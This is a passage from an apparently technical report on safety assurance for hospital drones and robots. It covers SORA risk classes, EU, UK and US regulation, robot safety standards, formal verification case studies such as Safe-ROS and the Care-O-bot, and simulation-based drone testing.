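| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The hospital's drone is rated SAIL III. Without the parachute it would be SAIL IV, and without any of the deductions, SAIL V. The higher levels are more expensive to meet. In the EU, national authorities can accept mostly declarations about a drone's design up to SAIL III. At SAIL IV the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft. Whether EASA examines the drone's design could therefore depend on how a disagreement about the number of helicopters crossing the town is resolved.

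The eighth step covers a drone that flies away. The operator calculates how far it could travel in three minutes at full speed. Here that is 4.5 kilometres, but JARUS sets a minimum of 5 kilometres. At SAIL III, this drone needs only the lowest level of containment if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight. A larger crowd, such as at a stadium, would require medium containment.

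The ninth step lists seventeen safety objectives and how robustly the operator must meet each one. JARUS grades a measure on how much it reduces risk and on how good the evidence for it is, and defines *robustness* as the lower of the two grades. Low robustness requires only the operator's declaration. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, usually tests or operating data, and high robustness requires an independent check. An excellent parachute backed only by a declaration has low robustness, so JARUS gives no deduction for it.

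| Safety objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
| Procedures are defined, validated and followed | High | High |
| The crew is trained | Medium | Medium |
| The design takes account of system safety and reliability | Low | Medium |
| Essential components follow an airworthiness design standard | Not required | Low (medium in the EU) |
| The drone can withstand bad weather | Medium | High |

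At SAIL III, only the objective on procedures needs high robustness. Nine objectives need medium robustness, six need low, and one is optional. The hospital must therefore have its procedures independently checked, but a declaration is enough for the reliability of the design. This division suits an aircraft with an active pilot better than one that makes most of its own decisions. JARUS intends SORA to apply to every level of automation, but six of the objectives concern the crew and their mistakes, and none deals specifically with learned software.

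In the last step, the operator assembles the documents into a portfolio, which JARUS describes as a structured argument supported by evidence. The portfolio is therefore a kind of safety case, with much of its structure fixed in advance.

SORA counts only deaths among people who are not involved in the flight. It leaves out non-fatal injuries, such as a pedestrian's broken arm, and harm to patients whose medicine arrives late. JARUS also excludes damage to critical infrastructure, and recommends assessing it separately with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. An operator inspecting a power station could therefore complete SORA without assessing the damage a collision would do to the station.

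### Where SORA applies

EASA adopted SORA 2.5 on 15 September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). It is an "acceptable means of compliance", an optional way for operators to satisfy the law. The previous version, 2.0, also remains in force, and each country decides how long to accept new applications under it. EASA recommended six months. Norway set a deadline of 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025).

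EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it considered them disproportionate, but it still advises operators to look for vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III, which is just above the hospital drone's level. The security flaws in the TUG hospital robot suggest that a small delivery machine can be worth attacking.

Britain has its own version, UK SORA, which took effect on 23 April 2025 (Mortimer, 2025, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*). The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) revised it in *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), published on 3 July, and the new text of the main method applies from 1 October 2026. Operators now need only declare that they meet the requirements for low containment, and for medium containment they need only agree their approach with the CAA, according to Unmanned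 Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*. The CAA also recognised industry standards for parachutes and for systems that end a flight in an emergency.

The CAA assumes that an application which follows UK SORA meets JARUS's safety targets, and is working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind those targets. The hospital can therefore show that it followed the tables correctly, but the link between the tables and the number of deaths still needs better evidence.

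### The American proposal

The United States does not yet have a general rule for routine BVLOS flights, so operators rely on individual waivers and exemptions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency proposed a rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Congress had given it 16 months from then to finish, but it missed that deadline on 7 December 2026. The next morning, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

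The proposed Part 108 relies more on published limits than SORA does. A manufacturer would declare that a drone meets industry standards that the FAA accepts. An operator would then apply for a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. Limits on the operation would depend on factors such as the drone's weight, the size of the fleet and the population below. The hospital would mainly check whether its drone and route fell within those limits, whereas under SORA it argues that roofs and a parachute reduce its ground risk from 6 to 4.

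The two approaches also divide responsibility for avoiding collisions differently. In Britain, a BVLOS drone outside reserved airspace needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, to replace a pilot's lookout from the cockpit. The FAA proposed giving drones priority, in some circumstances, over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA, an association of private pilots, objected because it wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026, so the final rule may differ from the proposal.

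### The Machinery Regulation and AI

A delivery robot on a hospital ward comes under product law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, keep technical records and mark the product as compliant. For many machines the manufacturer can do all this alone, but an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this covers a detector trained before sale and then left unchanged.

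The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from one list in the AI Act to another, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to machines directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

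The Commission still has to write those requirements. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards bodies produce AI standards for the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use suitable standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, emphasises that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

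This could leave a gap of about eighteen months. A manufacturer that starts selling a delivery robot in March 2027 would have to show that the robot is safe, but might have no AI-specific requirements in machinery law to work from. The AMLAS method could help fill the gap, although following it would not create a legal presumption that the robot complies.

The legal definition of "safety function" may also cause trouble. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only improves efficiency or convenience. A detector that stops the delivery robot's wheels for a patient would therefore count, unlike software that chooses the quickest corridor. But a manufacturer could describe the camera as a navigation aid and name the laser scanner as the safety device. The scanner sweeps above a fallen patient's arm, so the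 patient's safety would depend on the camera, which the stricter rules would not cover.

### What the robot standards ask for

Standards turn broad legal requirements into specific ones. If the EU has officially listed a standard for a regulation, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in two parts. The first covers the robot itself, including its emergency stop and its limits on speed and movement. The second covers the finished installation, including tools, workpieces and surroundings, and is written for the company that assembles it. The 2025 edition added material that ISO had previously published separately on people and robots sharing a workspace, including limits on contact force. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because even a low-force arm becomes dangerous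 when someone fits a blade to it.

ISO 13482 is closer to hospital work than factory standards are. ISO published it in 2014 for "personal care robots", such as mobile servants, wearable devices that support movement, and machines that carry people. ISO later set out to revise it to cover service robots in general. Under the standard, manufacturers should remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective functions, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. It covers problems that might be missing from a factory standard, such as a robot so quiet that people do not notice it. The 2014 edition excludes flying robots and medical devices.

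Both standards depend on others that grade the reliability of safety functions. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and uses four safety integrity levels. IEC 62061 adapts this approach to machines. ISO 13849-1, also for machines, uses performance levels from *a* to *e*. Level *d* requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level *e* fewer than one per ten million.

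Engineers choose a level under ISO 13849-1 by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they can avoid it. A collision with the delivery robot could break a patient's hip, and people use the corridor all day. The stopping function therefore needs level *d* if people can usually step aside, or level *e* if many cannot. The same robot might need a more reliable stop on a ward for frail patients than in an office.

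These levels apply to failures of the control system. A scanner that scans above the patient's arm has not failed, so even a robot with a level *e* stopping function could run over the hand. The levels are also hard to apply to learned detectors. Developers usually measure these detectors' errors per image, which are hard to convert into dangerous failures per hour. Errors in successive images are often related, since a blanket that hides a patient in one image will probably hide them in the next.

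### When a hospital robot is a medical device

Whether a robot is a medical device depends on the purpose for which its manufacturer sells it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, medical purposes include diagnosing, monitoring and treating disease or injury. A surgical robot therefore qualifies, as does one that exercises a patient's leg as treatment after a stroke. A robot that carries linen and boxed medicines between hospital floors normally does not.

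A new feature can change which rules apply to a hospital delivery robot. A detector that finds people on the floor so that the robot can stop is part of the machine's safety system. If the manufacturer also sells it as a way to monitor patients and alert nurses to falls, the robot may become a medical device, even though its software is almost the same. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the alerts work for patients. Machinery requirements can still apply where they address a hazard, such as crushing by a moving part, more specifically than the medical device rules do.

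The 2026 change to the AI Act makes the boundary between machinery and medical devices more important. The European Union removed only machinery from the Act's first list, so medical devices stayed on it. From 2 August 2028, the Act's high-risk requirements are due to apply directly to AI in a surgical robot that needs outside assessment. The manufacturer of a delivery robot will look to machinery law for the equivalent rules.

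### Fixed rules or case-by-case argument

An advantage of fixed requirements is that people know what to do before they spend money. A small company can design to a stated stopping distance or failure rate, and an inspector can check the result without first judging a long argument. Competitors also face the same test, and a well-written but careless safety case, like the Nimrod's, is less likely to be accepted.

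Operators' experience with SORA supports this view. According to Unmanned Airspace's *British Standards Institution publishes guide to UK SORA operations*, the British Standards Institution found that UK SORA sometimes requires a standard or another method acceptable to the CAA, but that in many instances nobody has identified one. An operator must then prepare evidence without knowing whether it will be enough. In the EU, operators and national authorities asked for clearer text after nearly four years of using SORA. EASA received 855 comments on its draft of the new version, and most of the suggestions were to clarify who had to provide which evidence.

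The best argument for the case-by-case approach is that nobody can write a good rule for a machine they have not imagined. For example, manufacturers of driverless industrial trucks test obstacle detection with cylinders that represent a leg and a person lying down. A truck could pass both tests and still miss an outstretched arm, which is much thinner than a body. Engineers who had to argue that the truck was safe on a particular hospital ward would be more likely to notice this risk, especially if a nurse reviewed their argument.

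Fixed rules are also slow to arrive. The FAA published its proposal nearly eleven months late, then missed the deadline for the final version. The EU's AI requirements for machinery may not be in force until 2028, and ISO 10218 went fourteen years between editions. Until a rule exists, operators have to argue for the safety of each operation individually anyway, often without an agreed method.

JARUS favoured case-by-case assessment in principle. It describes SORA as a set of safety objectives rather than prescriptive requirements, and warns against using it as a checklist. In practice, SORA uses tables to set how much evidence operators must provide, but how they provide it is open to argument. Operators can also propose their own ground risk calculation if the tables don't suit their drone.

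The British changes suggest a sensible division between fixed rules and local assessment. The CAA can certify a drone design for a given SAIL, so that each operator does not have to justify it again, and it now recognises standards for parachutes. Parachutes suit fixed rules because they work in much the same way over any town. The helipad is a local problem, so the hospital still has to show how its drone will stay clear of an air ambulance that arrives without notice.

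## Formal proof of robot behaviour

There are standards for parts such as a drone's parachute, but no standard lists the right decisions for a robot in a busy hospital corridor, so engineers have to check the decision-making software itself. *Formal verification* does this by mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search, and covers every situation that a model or program allows.

In *model checking*, a computer checks every state that a model of the robot can reach. A typical property is "the delivery robot never moves with its cabinet open". Suppose the model records only whether the cabinet is open and whether the robot is moving, and the robot may set off only when the cabinet is closed. The checker starts with a stationary robot and a closed cabinet, then follows every possible event. The robot can set off and a nurse can open the cabinet while it moves, so the property fails, and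 the checker prints this sequence of events as a *counterexample*. If the engineers add a lock that engages whenever the robot moves, the checker covers every reachable state and finds no violation.

*Deductive proof* uses logic to derive a property of a program from its text. It suits properties such as "the speed command never exceeds 1.2 metres per second", which must hold for more inputs than any search could list. If the program outputs the smaller of the requested speed and 1.2, the proof has two cases. The program leaves a request of 1.2 or less unchanged and reduces a higher one to 1.2.

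*Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely an outcome is in a model where each event has a probability. It can check a property such as "the robot reaches the ward without running out of battery on at least 99% of trips". The result can be only as accurate as the probabilities that the engineers put in.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers write many of these properties in *temporal logic*, which adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. "Always", written G for "globally", means now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written F for "future", means now or at some later moment. The formula G (called → F arrived) means that whenever a nurse calls the robot, it eventually arrives.

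"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a week to arrive still satisfies the formula. No finite test can show that a robot has violated it, because the robot might still arrive after the test ends. These limits may be tolerable for a linen delivery but not for braking.

### The Care-O-bot

Some of the earlier work on robots near people used the Care-O-bot, a robot butler with an arm and a tray. The robot operated in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary suburban house full of sensors. Its software had 31 default behaviours, such as answering the door or reminding someone to take medicine. Each behaviour had a priority, and a higher-priority behaviour could interrupt some of the others.

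Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, checked seven properties of these behaviours in a model with 130,593 reachable states. Three held and four failed, as the researchers had predicted, and each check took less than 13 seconds. One failed property was that if the fridge door stays open and nobody has told the user, the robot will eventually go to the living room and announce it. The doorbell has a higher priority, so the announcement might never happen. Once the robot has begun the fridge alert, nothing can interrupt it, and the checker confirmed that the alert always finishes.

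Members of the same team had earlier used a simpler model to prove that the robot always went to the kitchen when the user told it to. That proof was correct for its model, in which the doorbell never rang and the person could do only one thing at a time. When Dixon and colleagues let the sensors change at any moment and added the priorities and interruptions, they could no longer prove any of the earlier properties.

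Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, used a log of 569 sensor entries to expand their model of the person. The log was recorded while someone lived in the house for about four and a half days. The person's options grew from 6 activities to 26, and then to 133 combinations of overlapping activities. For most properties, the model grew from about 300,000 states to more than 4 million, and the time for a check rose from 10 seconds to about 14 minutes. All four properties held in every version of the model.

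These proofs assume that the sensors are always right. In one of them, the researchers wanted the robot to remind the person to take medicine at 5 p.m., but their formula requires only that the robot eventually records that the medicine is due, so a robot that never spoke to the person would satisfy it. In Dixon and colleagues' list of behaviours, both the doorbell and the fridge alert can interrupt the medicine reminder.

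### Safe-ROS: proving a separate safety function

Another approach leaves most of the robot unproved and adds a small, separate program that can stop it. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tried this on an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot, for inspecting a nuclear waste store. The robot's ordinary navigation software runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used open-source software that connects a robot's programs. The navigation software estimates the robot's position from laser scans, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels. Because it relies on estimates, it can steer the robot too close to an obstacle.

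The researchers gave the safety function one requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. The function works in three steps:

1. A program reads the laser scan. If the smallest distance is below 5 centimetres, it adds "too close" to the beliefs of a software agent. A "belief" here is an entry in the agent's memory.
2. The agent has a single plan. When "too close" appears, it sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped".
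3. An interceptor program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes speed commands on, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

To prove that the agent follows the requirement, the researchers wrote the requirement in a restricted form of English, which a tool called FRET translated into temporal logic as G (too close → F stopped). The formula replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because their model checker cannot represent explicit times. The checker then explored every possible run of the agent program, using simulated beliefs in place of laser data. It confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

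This result is much weaker than "the robot stops in time". The agent adds the belief "stopped" itself, straight after sending the signal and without checking the wheels, so a robot with failed brakes would satisfy the property. The simulated beliefs may also be incomplete, because the code that Benjumea and colleagues print for them supplies "stopped" at random but never "too close". If their full program also omits "too close", the property holds trivially, because the agent never has the belief that should make it act. Engineers can rule this out by checking that the model can reach a state in which the agent believes it is too close.

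The interceptor needed its own proof, since a stop signal is useless if the navigation software can override it. The researchers rewrote the interceptor's core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny automatically proved three obligations:

| Part of the interceptor | What Dafny proved |
|---|---|
| Start-up | No stop request is active. |
| Receiving a message from the safety agent | The stop request switches on or off as the message directs. |
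| Receiving a speed command | If a stop request is active, the output is zero. Otherwise the output equals the command. |

The interceptor on the robot is written in Python, so these proofs apply to it only if the Dafny version matches it. The two may differ in how a stop ends. Benjumea and colleagues describe a robot that drives again when no new stop signals arrive, whereas in the Dafny version a stop lasts until a message cancels it. If the connection to the safety agent broke, the robot they describe would receive no new stop signals and could drive on towards the obstacle. It would be safer to require a regular "all clear" message before the robot may move.

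The researchers also tested the complete system. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its start. The navigation software took the robot too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust the software's settings, and the safety function still stopped the robot several times afterwards. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. It stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They do not report how many runs they made, how fast the robot was going or how much space was left, so the tests cannot be used to estimate how often it would fail.

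In this prototype, the safety function and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a scanner failure could disable both. The researchers want to separate the two in a final version. They also warn that the robot might stop near a hazard.

### Whether 5 centimetres is enough

The proof leaves open how far the robot travels before it stops. That distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

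where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. The robot covers vt during the delay. It then brakes for v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a).

In an illustrative example, a robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, has a delay of 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 5 centimetres during the delay and another 12.5 while braking, or 17.5 centimetres altogether. If the stop were triggered only 5 centimetres from an obstacle, the robot would cover that distance during the delay and hit the obstacle at full speed.

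If d is 0.05 metres, the maximum safe speed v is about 0.23 metres per second, roughly a sixth of walking pace. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the maximum would fall to 0.17 metres per second. Neither figure includes a margin for error.

The scanner's position could make this worse. The code that Benjumea and colleagues print compares the smallest laser reading directly with 5 centimetres, but a scanner measures distance from itself, not from the robot's bumper. If the scanner were mounted 20 centimetres behind the bumper and nothing corrected for the offset, the robot would hit an obstacle ahead before the reading fell to 5 centimetres.

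A better requirement would make the trigger distance increase with speed and set a deadline for the stop. The researchers list checking such real-time properties as future work. Even then, t and a would have to come from measurements of the real robot.

### Checks that update the safety argument

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects proofs to the safety case. Like Safe-ROS, the work received funding from CRADLE, a British research partnership on robots for demanding environments. Its example is an imagined robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A "safety wrapper" oversees the robot in three modes: Patrol at full speed, Caution at reduced speed, and Emergency Retrieval, in which the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it.

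They modelled the wrapper in RoboChart, a language that describes a robot's software as states and the transitions between them. A model checker found 209 states and 415 transitions, or 624 transitions when the model included timing. It confirmed that the wrapper never gets stuck and is deterministic, so the same events always lead to the same response. Another property requires the wrapper to command full speed after a green radiation reading, reduced speed after amber, and zero speed after red. The formal rule excludes wrong commands but not missing ones, so a wrapper that did nothing would satisfy it. Engineers therefore also need the check that the wrapper never gets stuck.

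The researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to answer questions about likelihood. They assumed that each move carries a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone, and that each radiation sample has an 8% chance of reaching the warning level and a 2% chance of reaching the critical level. At 1% per move, the risk of entering a forbidden zone during a four-move patrol is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. At 3% per move, it could be as high as 11.5%. The scenario is hypothetical, so neither the 1% nor the 3% risk is based on measurements.

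In the same model, the battery is too small for a complete patrol at full speed. Each move uses 20% of the charge, so the patrol ends with 20% left, below the safe minimum of 30%. Engineers could discover this before building anything, and shorten the route or fit a larger battery.

Writing the properties can introduce mistakes. One PRISM formula is meant to state that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. As printed, it requires that the robot will certainly, at some point, be in Caution mode with a warning-level reading. A patrol that met no raised radiation would violate it, even if the robot behaved correctly. The intended meaning is closer to G (warning → F caution).

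The researchers' plugin, PRISM2GSN, turns the results into a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument. The top claim is that the robot satisfies all the properties. Below it, each property has its own claim, with the formula as context and the PRISM result as evidence. If a change of route raised the forbidden-zone risk from 3.9% to 5%, the new figure would appear in the argument automatically.

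This removes one source of error, but people must still decide whether 5% is acceptable. The plugin responds to the property file, so an engineer who changed only the model's probabilities might have to save that file again to update the argument. Engineers also link the RoboChart results by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose that monitors reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails during operation, but they have not yet built that part.

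### LeanSafeHRC: proving the program itself

The Safe-ROS researchers proved properties of a rewritten version of their interceptor. In *LEANSAFEHRC*, Rashid (2026) instead proves properties of the program that runs, a monitor written in Lean 4, which is a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. The monitor is for robots that work side by side with people, for example on an assembly task. It assigns one of four risk levels based on the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal.

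| Risk level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No person is present, or the person is far enough away. | Continue |
| Warning | The person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast. | Reduce speed |
| Danger | The person is within the stopping distance, or the contact force is too high. | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Someone has triggered the emergency signal. | Emergency stop |

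Rashid proved three main theorems about the monitor. It always chooses a response that the safety policy allows at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue without restriction only when the level is "safe". It also chooses the least restrictive response allowed, which limits needless stops. In seven test situations, the monitor gave the expected responses.

There are only four levels and four responses, so a careful reader could check most of this by hand. The theorems hold for any choice of thresholds, including dangerous ones such as a stopping distance of 1 centimetre. The monitor lets the robot continue when the detector reports that nobody is present, even if the detector has missed a patient.

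Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or to live sensors, so the delay between a sensor reading and the start of braking is unknown. Nobody can calculate a safe stopping distance without knowing that delay. The monitor also checks each moment separately, so it cannot slow the robot in response to someone walking quickly towards it.

### Neural networks

The Safe-ROS agent has one rule, but a neural network that recognises people may contain millions of learned numbers. Verification tools treat such a network as a long calculation. They start with one image and a permitted change to each pixel, such as making it slightly brighter or darker, and work out the range of values each layer can produce. If the score for "person" stays above the detection threshold throughout the final range, the network detects the person in every image the permitted changes can produce.

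The ranges a tool calculates can be wider than the true ranges. Suppose a value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later layer subtracts x from itself. The answer is always zero, but a tool that treats the two copies of x as independent calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers until the tool cannot prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this, but their running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

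Engineers have applied these methods to working robots. Farrell and colleagues describe a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified parts of the control system and the neural networks that label the vehicle's sonar images. They also used simulation and, while the vehicle was operating, calculated which states it could reach.

Proofs about pixel changes cover only images close to the chosen one, so a proof for an image of a standing nurse does not extend to one of a patient lying under a blanket. Benjumea and colleagues put a verified safety function around the image processing and path planning software, which they leave unverified because their methods cannot represent it well.

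### The objection that proofs concern models

Critics of formal verification object that a proof applies to a model and not to the real machine, which can injure people. The Care-O-bot supports this objection, since its earlier proofs depended on a doorbell that never rang. So does a robot arm for catching space debris, another case from Farrell and colleagues. Its developers formalised 20 requirements and used both Dafny proofs and monitors. Some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation, but limitations emerged on the physical hardware.

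Supporters reply that a small safety function needs few assumptions. For Safe-ROS, the scanner must detect the obstacle, the stop signal must arrive, the Python interceptor must match its Dafny version, the brakes must work, and the trigger distance must be long enough. Engineers can test each of these separately and do not have to prove anything about the navigation software, which makes this kind of design more practical than proving the whole robot correct.

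A short list of assumptions can still include a difficult one. For example, the delivery robot's scanner does not detect the fallen patient's arm, and no proof about the stopping logic would change that.

Proof may also be least useful for the simplest functions. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the job of their current safety function. They want to add responses that a switch cannot provide, such as guiding the robot back to a door. A proof of that function would have to assume that the robot knows its position and that the way back is clear, so it would depend on more assumptions that engineers must test.

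Proof is probably most useful for software with many interacting rules. Someone reading the Care-O-bot's 31 behaviours one at a time could easily miss that a ringing doorbell can interrupt a medicine reminder, but a model checker would find that sequence if the engineers used it to check for such interruptions.

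## Simulation and the statistics of failure-free testing

Proofs about a robot's rules usually leave out friction, wind and slipping grippers, which a simulator at least approximates. Engineers run the robot's own control software on a computer, feed it artificial sensor readings, and calculate how the machine would move. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) points out that a simulated crash hurts nobody and costs almost nothing, and that engineers can repeat the scenario as often as they like. It adds that many commercial drone developers still rely heavily on real flights, often because they lack the time or equipment for simulation.

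### How engineers build a simulated test

A test begins with a scenario description, a file that lists everything the simulator has to recreate. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) describe one format in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, their report on a competition for software that tests drones. Each file gives the drone's settings, its route, and the size, position and angle of up to four boxes. The boxes must be more than 10 metres tall, so that the drone has to fly round them, and must leave a way through. A test also needs a rule for deciding whether the drone failed, which in the competition means crashing or coming within 1.5 metres of a box.

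Randomly placed boxes mostly cause no trouble, so engineers use software to search for layouts that make the drone fail. A simple search program runs a test, measures how close the drone came to a box, moves the boxes slightly and tries again, keeping any change that brought the drone closer. Other programs build the layout one box at a time, or train a neural network to generate dangerous layouts.

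*Coverage* measures how much of the possible variety of situations the tests include. Suppose engineers sort the delivery robot's encounters into five types of corridor, four kinds of person and three floor conditions, which makes 60 combinations. Tests that include 45 of these have 75% coverage. Even tests with complete coverage would omit foil balloons at scanner height if nobody had made them a category.

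Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, which they call *fault injection*. They might cut the delivery robot's camera feed halfway down a corridor, or delay its brake command by half a second, and check whether it still stops in time.

### The drone testing competitions

Six new tools and one existing one took part in the 2024 competition. Each could run up to 200 simulations on each of six missions, and together they reported 1,927 failing tests. That total is hard to interpret because the same test can give a different result each time it runs, so the organisers re-ran a random sample of at most 20 tests per tool and mission, five times each. The tool CAMBA had reported 33 failing tests for one mission. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the results in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* and found that none of the tests sampled from those 33 counted as failing.

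A single full simulation can take several minutes, as Shrinah and Eder (2025) noted in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. Their tool first screened layouts in a much simpler simulator. The 2026 method uses a small neural network for the screening instead:

1. The researchers simulated 2,716 random pairs of boxes along one straight route, and trained the network to predict how close the drone would come to a box.
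2. For a new route, the software selects one leg, then shifts and rotates it until it lines up with the training route.
3. The network screens many random layouts and keeps a varied set that it predicts will be dangerous.
4. The full simulator checks this shortlist.

Shrinah and colleagues ran 900 full simulations on three missions, and the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box in 375 of them (42%). The figure was about 10% for the random layouts in the training data, but those were on a different, simpler route. The network's typical error was 0.71 metres on the mission where only one leg crossed the obstacle area, and 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the other two. The full simulation is still necessary because an error of 1.46 metres is almost as large as the 1.5-metre danger limit.

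These 375 failing tests may come from far fewer faults. By the measures of the 2026 competition, the method produced the most varied box layouts of the four tools compared but some of the least varied flights, so the drone may have been repeating the same mistake. The 42% figure is also not the chance that a drone will fly too close to something on an ordinary trip, because the software was designed to choose layouts that were likely to cause trouble.

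The tests are also narrow. Khatiri and colleagues hoped to add trees, wind and lighting changes in later years, but ICST's 2026 call for entries, *UAV Testing Competition*, still describes tests that vary only the size and position of objects. Neither Khatiri and colleagues nor Shrinah and colleagues report flying any of the tests on a real drone, so the proportion of failures that would recur outside the simulator is unknown.

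### Simulated faults on a real drone

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated failures on a real aircraft. They tested their own search-and-rescue drone software, focusing on changes of flight mode, such as when a pilot takes over from the autopilot. Their program waited until the simulated drone reached a chosen point in its mission, then sent a command after a random delay. In some tests it also added wind, satellite positioning errors or compass interference.

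The drone failed 77 of 11,160 simulated tests, which took 248 hours to run. Grouping similar failures left eleven cases. Three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the pass/fail rules, and the other eight were genuine. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of ordinary testing, which included hundreds of real flights.

In one of these cases, the pilot tried to take manual control during take-off. The drone did not respond to any command sent within the first second or to 65% of those sent between one and five seconds, but it responded to all the later ones. The developers had not known that the command worked only after the autopilot had left its start-up mode. A pilot who saw someone walk towards a drone as it took off would need manual control immediately.

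The researchers tried six of the eight faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred, including the take-off fault. In another of the four, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and nearly crashed before the pilot rescued it. The two that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross, which suggests that the simulator models geofences poorly. Six faults are too few to estimate the recurrence rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 96%.

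Simulators can also miss faults that are common in reality. *HIFuzz* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a bug that affected about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. At that rate, 20 real take-offs would have about a 95% chance of revealing the bug, while more runs in the same simulator might never reveal it.

### Three methods on one robot

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used proof, simulation and experiment to check one another. They studied BERT 2, an upper-body humanoid at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and says that it is ready. Before letting go, it checks three conditions:

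- **Gaze:** the person's head is turned towards the leg.
- **Hand position:** the person's hand is on the leg.
- **Pressure:** the robot's fingers shift slightly as the person takes the weight.

If the robot does not detect all three in time, it should keep holding the leg. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

The work began with a formal model in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used in the nuclear patrol example, and a guess that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The model gave a success rate above 99.999%. The person in the model always behaved correctly, and the robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so a few wrong readings hardly mattered.

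In the simulator, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the leg slipped out of the robot's hand, a possibility the formal model did not include. But when the researchers ran the grasping part of the task 100 times on the real robot, it dropped the leg only three times, so the simulated grip was much too weak.

Ten volunteers then practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, after which each did ten handovers. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot failed to detect the person's pull in seven, apparently because the person pulled too gently. Its tracking system lost the leg in three, and the robot dropped the leg in two.

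After the researchers adjusted the simulator to match these results, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded. One run exposed a new fault in which the control software crashed because the program that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 real runs.

The researchers also corrected the formal model so that each sensor took only one reading per handover, and added the measured failure rates and the crash. Its success rate was now the chance of avoiding a crash, a drop, a missed pull and a lost leg:

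0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.88

| Method | First success rate | What it revealed |
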